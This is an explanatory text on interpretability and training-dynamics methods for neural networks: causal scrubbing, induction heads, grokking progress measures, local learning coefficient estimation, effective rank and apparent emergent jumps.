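Suppose the hypothesis is that one component contributes only the carry when the network adds 17 + 25. The researcher replaces that component's activation with its activation on a random problem that also has a carry, such as 68 + 14. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still output 42. For components that play no part under the hypothesis, the researcher uses activations from any random problem. The researcher makes all these replacements at once and measures how much the network's loss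 rises.

Both methods use activations from real prompts, but they detect different mistakes. An interchange intervention usually tests one variable and leaves the rest of the network alone, so it can succeed even if the researcher has no explanation for the rest. Scrubbing penalises a hypothesis for leaving out something the network's output depends on, but not for including too much, because a researcher who treats every detail of the input as relevant has nothing to replace. A good scrubbing score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is specific.

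Scrubbing doesn't automatically detect dormant pathways either. In the three-unit network, suppose a researcher hypothesizes that only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 matters. On an input of 1, the researcher keeps the activation along this direction and takes everything else from an input of 5. The hidden vector becomes (3, −2, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, the same as before the replacement, so the false hypothesis passes. It fails if the researcher states it using whole units, with h₁ and h₂ relevant and h₃ irrelevant, because taking h₃ from the other input changes the output from 1 to 5.

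## Measures followed through training

Researchers can save copies of a network as it trains, called checkpoints, and repeat a measurement on each one. They can then compare the resulting curve with the moment an ability appears. For example, if a group of attention heads produces an ability, the heads should form no later than the ability does. Researchers can't test this by measuring only the finished model.

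### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head attends to B when A occurs again and raises B's logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test the attention part of this on 25 random tokens repeated four times:

prefix-matching score = average share of a head's attention that goes to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token

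In "tree seven blue tree seven blue", the score at the second "tree" is the head's attention to the first "seven". The tokens are random so that common word pairings can't raise the score. A separate copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

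"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with more than one layer, the advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A 0.4-nat advantage means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Prefix-matching scores, which are used to identify induction heads, jumped in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change, as expected, because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position.

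When two measures change together during training, a third change may have caused both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. The timing is also imprecise in the large models, because the number of training steps doubled between checkpoints, leaving only about one checkpoint in the window. In the small models, the change began at about 1 billion tokens, while the learning rate was still rising, so the training schedule may have affected the timing.

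Two experiments provide stronger evidence. The first let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The second removed heads from small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. The team did not run ablations on the large models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is mainly correlational.

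The in-context learning score also stays the same when the losses at both positions improve equally, for example from 4.0 and 3.6 to 3.0 and 2.6. It is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what a head does with the token it attends to. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses this score alone to identify induction heads and reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more. But in the largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied, a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying. A few heads in their large models had high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores.

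### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs. The model soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

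They worked out that the finished network treats numbers as angles and adds them. For inputs a and b, the logit of a possible answer c is roughly:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each α_k is a fitted constant. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, while at other values of c they partly cancel. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. It also leads to two measures:

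- Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the parts of the logits that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies remain.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers should spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the removal, while the general algorithm should not.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
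|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore built the general algorithm gradually, before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute the jump to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. They argue that it removed the memorised answers once the general algorithm made them unnecessary. Experiments that changed the training support this explanation. The jump came much later with less weight decay, and it never came without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

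As Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss uses frequencies that are known only at the end of training, so it could miss a different algorithm that the network learned earlier and later lost. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to this task and can't predict when the jump will happen.

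### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require researchers to understand the algorithm first. It describes how many ways there are to change the weights without raising the loss much. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution w* whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity, which equals 1 in the examples below. The faster the volume shrinks, the higher the LLC:

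| Loss near a solution with two weights | LLC | Volume left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 50% |
| 100w₁² + 100w₂² | 1 | 50% |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | 71% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 71% |

The first two rows show that the LLC doesn't measure curvature. It is also invariant to any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the solution, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify.

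Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a transformer, so researchers sample weights near w* and measure how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*)

The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where L is the loss on n examples. A larger β concentrates the samples where the loss is low, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w*. If L(w) = w² and γ = 0, the average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct.

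The usual sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, moves the weights in small random steps:

step = −(η/2) × [nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w − w*)] + random noise with variance η

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters throughout training. For each checkpoint they ran 20 sampling chains of 200 steps, with batches of 100, step size η = 0.001, inverse temperature nβ = 21.7 and localization strength γ = 100. If η is too small, the estimate doesn't settle within a chain. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges, and if γ is too small, the sampler can move to a solution with lower loss.

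Even when the sampler behaves well, the settings affect the estimate. For a loss of aw², the formula gives λ̂ = nβa ÷ (2nβa + γ). With the settings above, this is 0.15 for a = 1 and 0.49 for a = 100, although the true LLC is 0.5 in both cases. The estimate can therefore change during training because the curvature changes. Curvature doesn't fully explain the estimate, however, since Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimate and the curvature moved in opposite directions for part of the training of another small transformer. Estimates made with different settings are hard to compare. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used values of η from 0.00001 to 0.003 across its experiments to keep the sampler stable.

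### Checks on the estimates

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. There is also no proof that the sampler converges on realistic networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, therefore tested five samplers on linear networks, where the exact LLC can be calculated. The one that adapts the step size for each weight was the most accurate, and it gave informative estimates in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Transformers are nonlinear, so this accuracy may not carry over to them.

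*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) found very similar LLC estimates for ten training runs of a small transformer, so the estimates are repeatable, though they could still be wrong. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with the compressibility of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed each checkpoint, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization), until the loss rose by a set amount. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs tended to be harder to compress, and for quantization the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports the ordering of the estimates but not their absolute values. Part of the correlation may arise because both quantities change steadily during training.

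### Training stages and types of head

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve flattens, then looked for other changes within each stage:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts using token positions and learns common phrases |
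| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds. Composition scores show that the heads of the future induction circuit began to connect in LM2, before their attention patterns changed measurably. The LLC fell during LM3, which suggests that the model became simpler. Current theories of how networks develop don't explain such falls.

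The match between stages and abilities suggests a connection but does not establish one. The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve flat. The team also searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, and something is likely to change during any long stage. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would show how surprising the match is.

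*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated an LLC for each head by varying only that head's weights. Heads of the same type had similar curves over training, and a clustering algorithm recovered the types from the curves alone. In the second layer, heads that memorised many phrases had higher LLCs than heads that followed simple rules, such as induction heads.

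Two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Ablation supported this difference, showing that the head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of the LLC estimates more than their exact values.

### Effective rank from pretraining to post-training

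The effective rank of a model's activations can both fall and rise as the model improves. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed it in OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It collapsed early in pretraining, then grew substantially around the time when memorisation of short token sequences peaked. Fine-tuning on example responses or on human preferences brought back the dynamics of this growth phase. This fine-tuning improved performance on data like the training data but made the models less robust on other data.

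The inputs used to compute a measure can change the result. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on time series. The model's average effective rank fell only moderately on time series but dropped from about 165 to 25 on text, where its predictions also got worse. Averaging over layers obscured that the rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones.

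In the 108 small models trained for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), the effective rank of the unembedding matrix helped predict performance but did not determine it.

### Thresholds and apparent jumps

Some sudden jumps in benchmark results come from the scoring method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts an answer as correct only if an underlying score exceeds a threshold, so the result can jump while the underlying score rises smoothly. Suppose all ten tokens of an answer must be right. If token errors are independent, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%.

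Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models are artefacts of measures that apply a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) avoids the threshold by looking for simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary use. However, these measures may change together because they describe the same text.

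Other jumps remain even when the measure is continuous and has no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability of the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and found that their scores still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure of error. Test loss, which is also continuous, dropped suddenly in the modular-addition network.

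A continuous score can still make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an induction head must find one matching token among 100, and its raw attention score for that token exceeds each of the others by s. The softmax gives the matching token 7% of the attention when s = 2, 60% when s = 5 and 97% when s = 8. A steady rise in s would therefore look like a jump in the prefix-matching score. Plotting the raw attention scores alongside the prefix-matching score would show whether the head changed abruptly.
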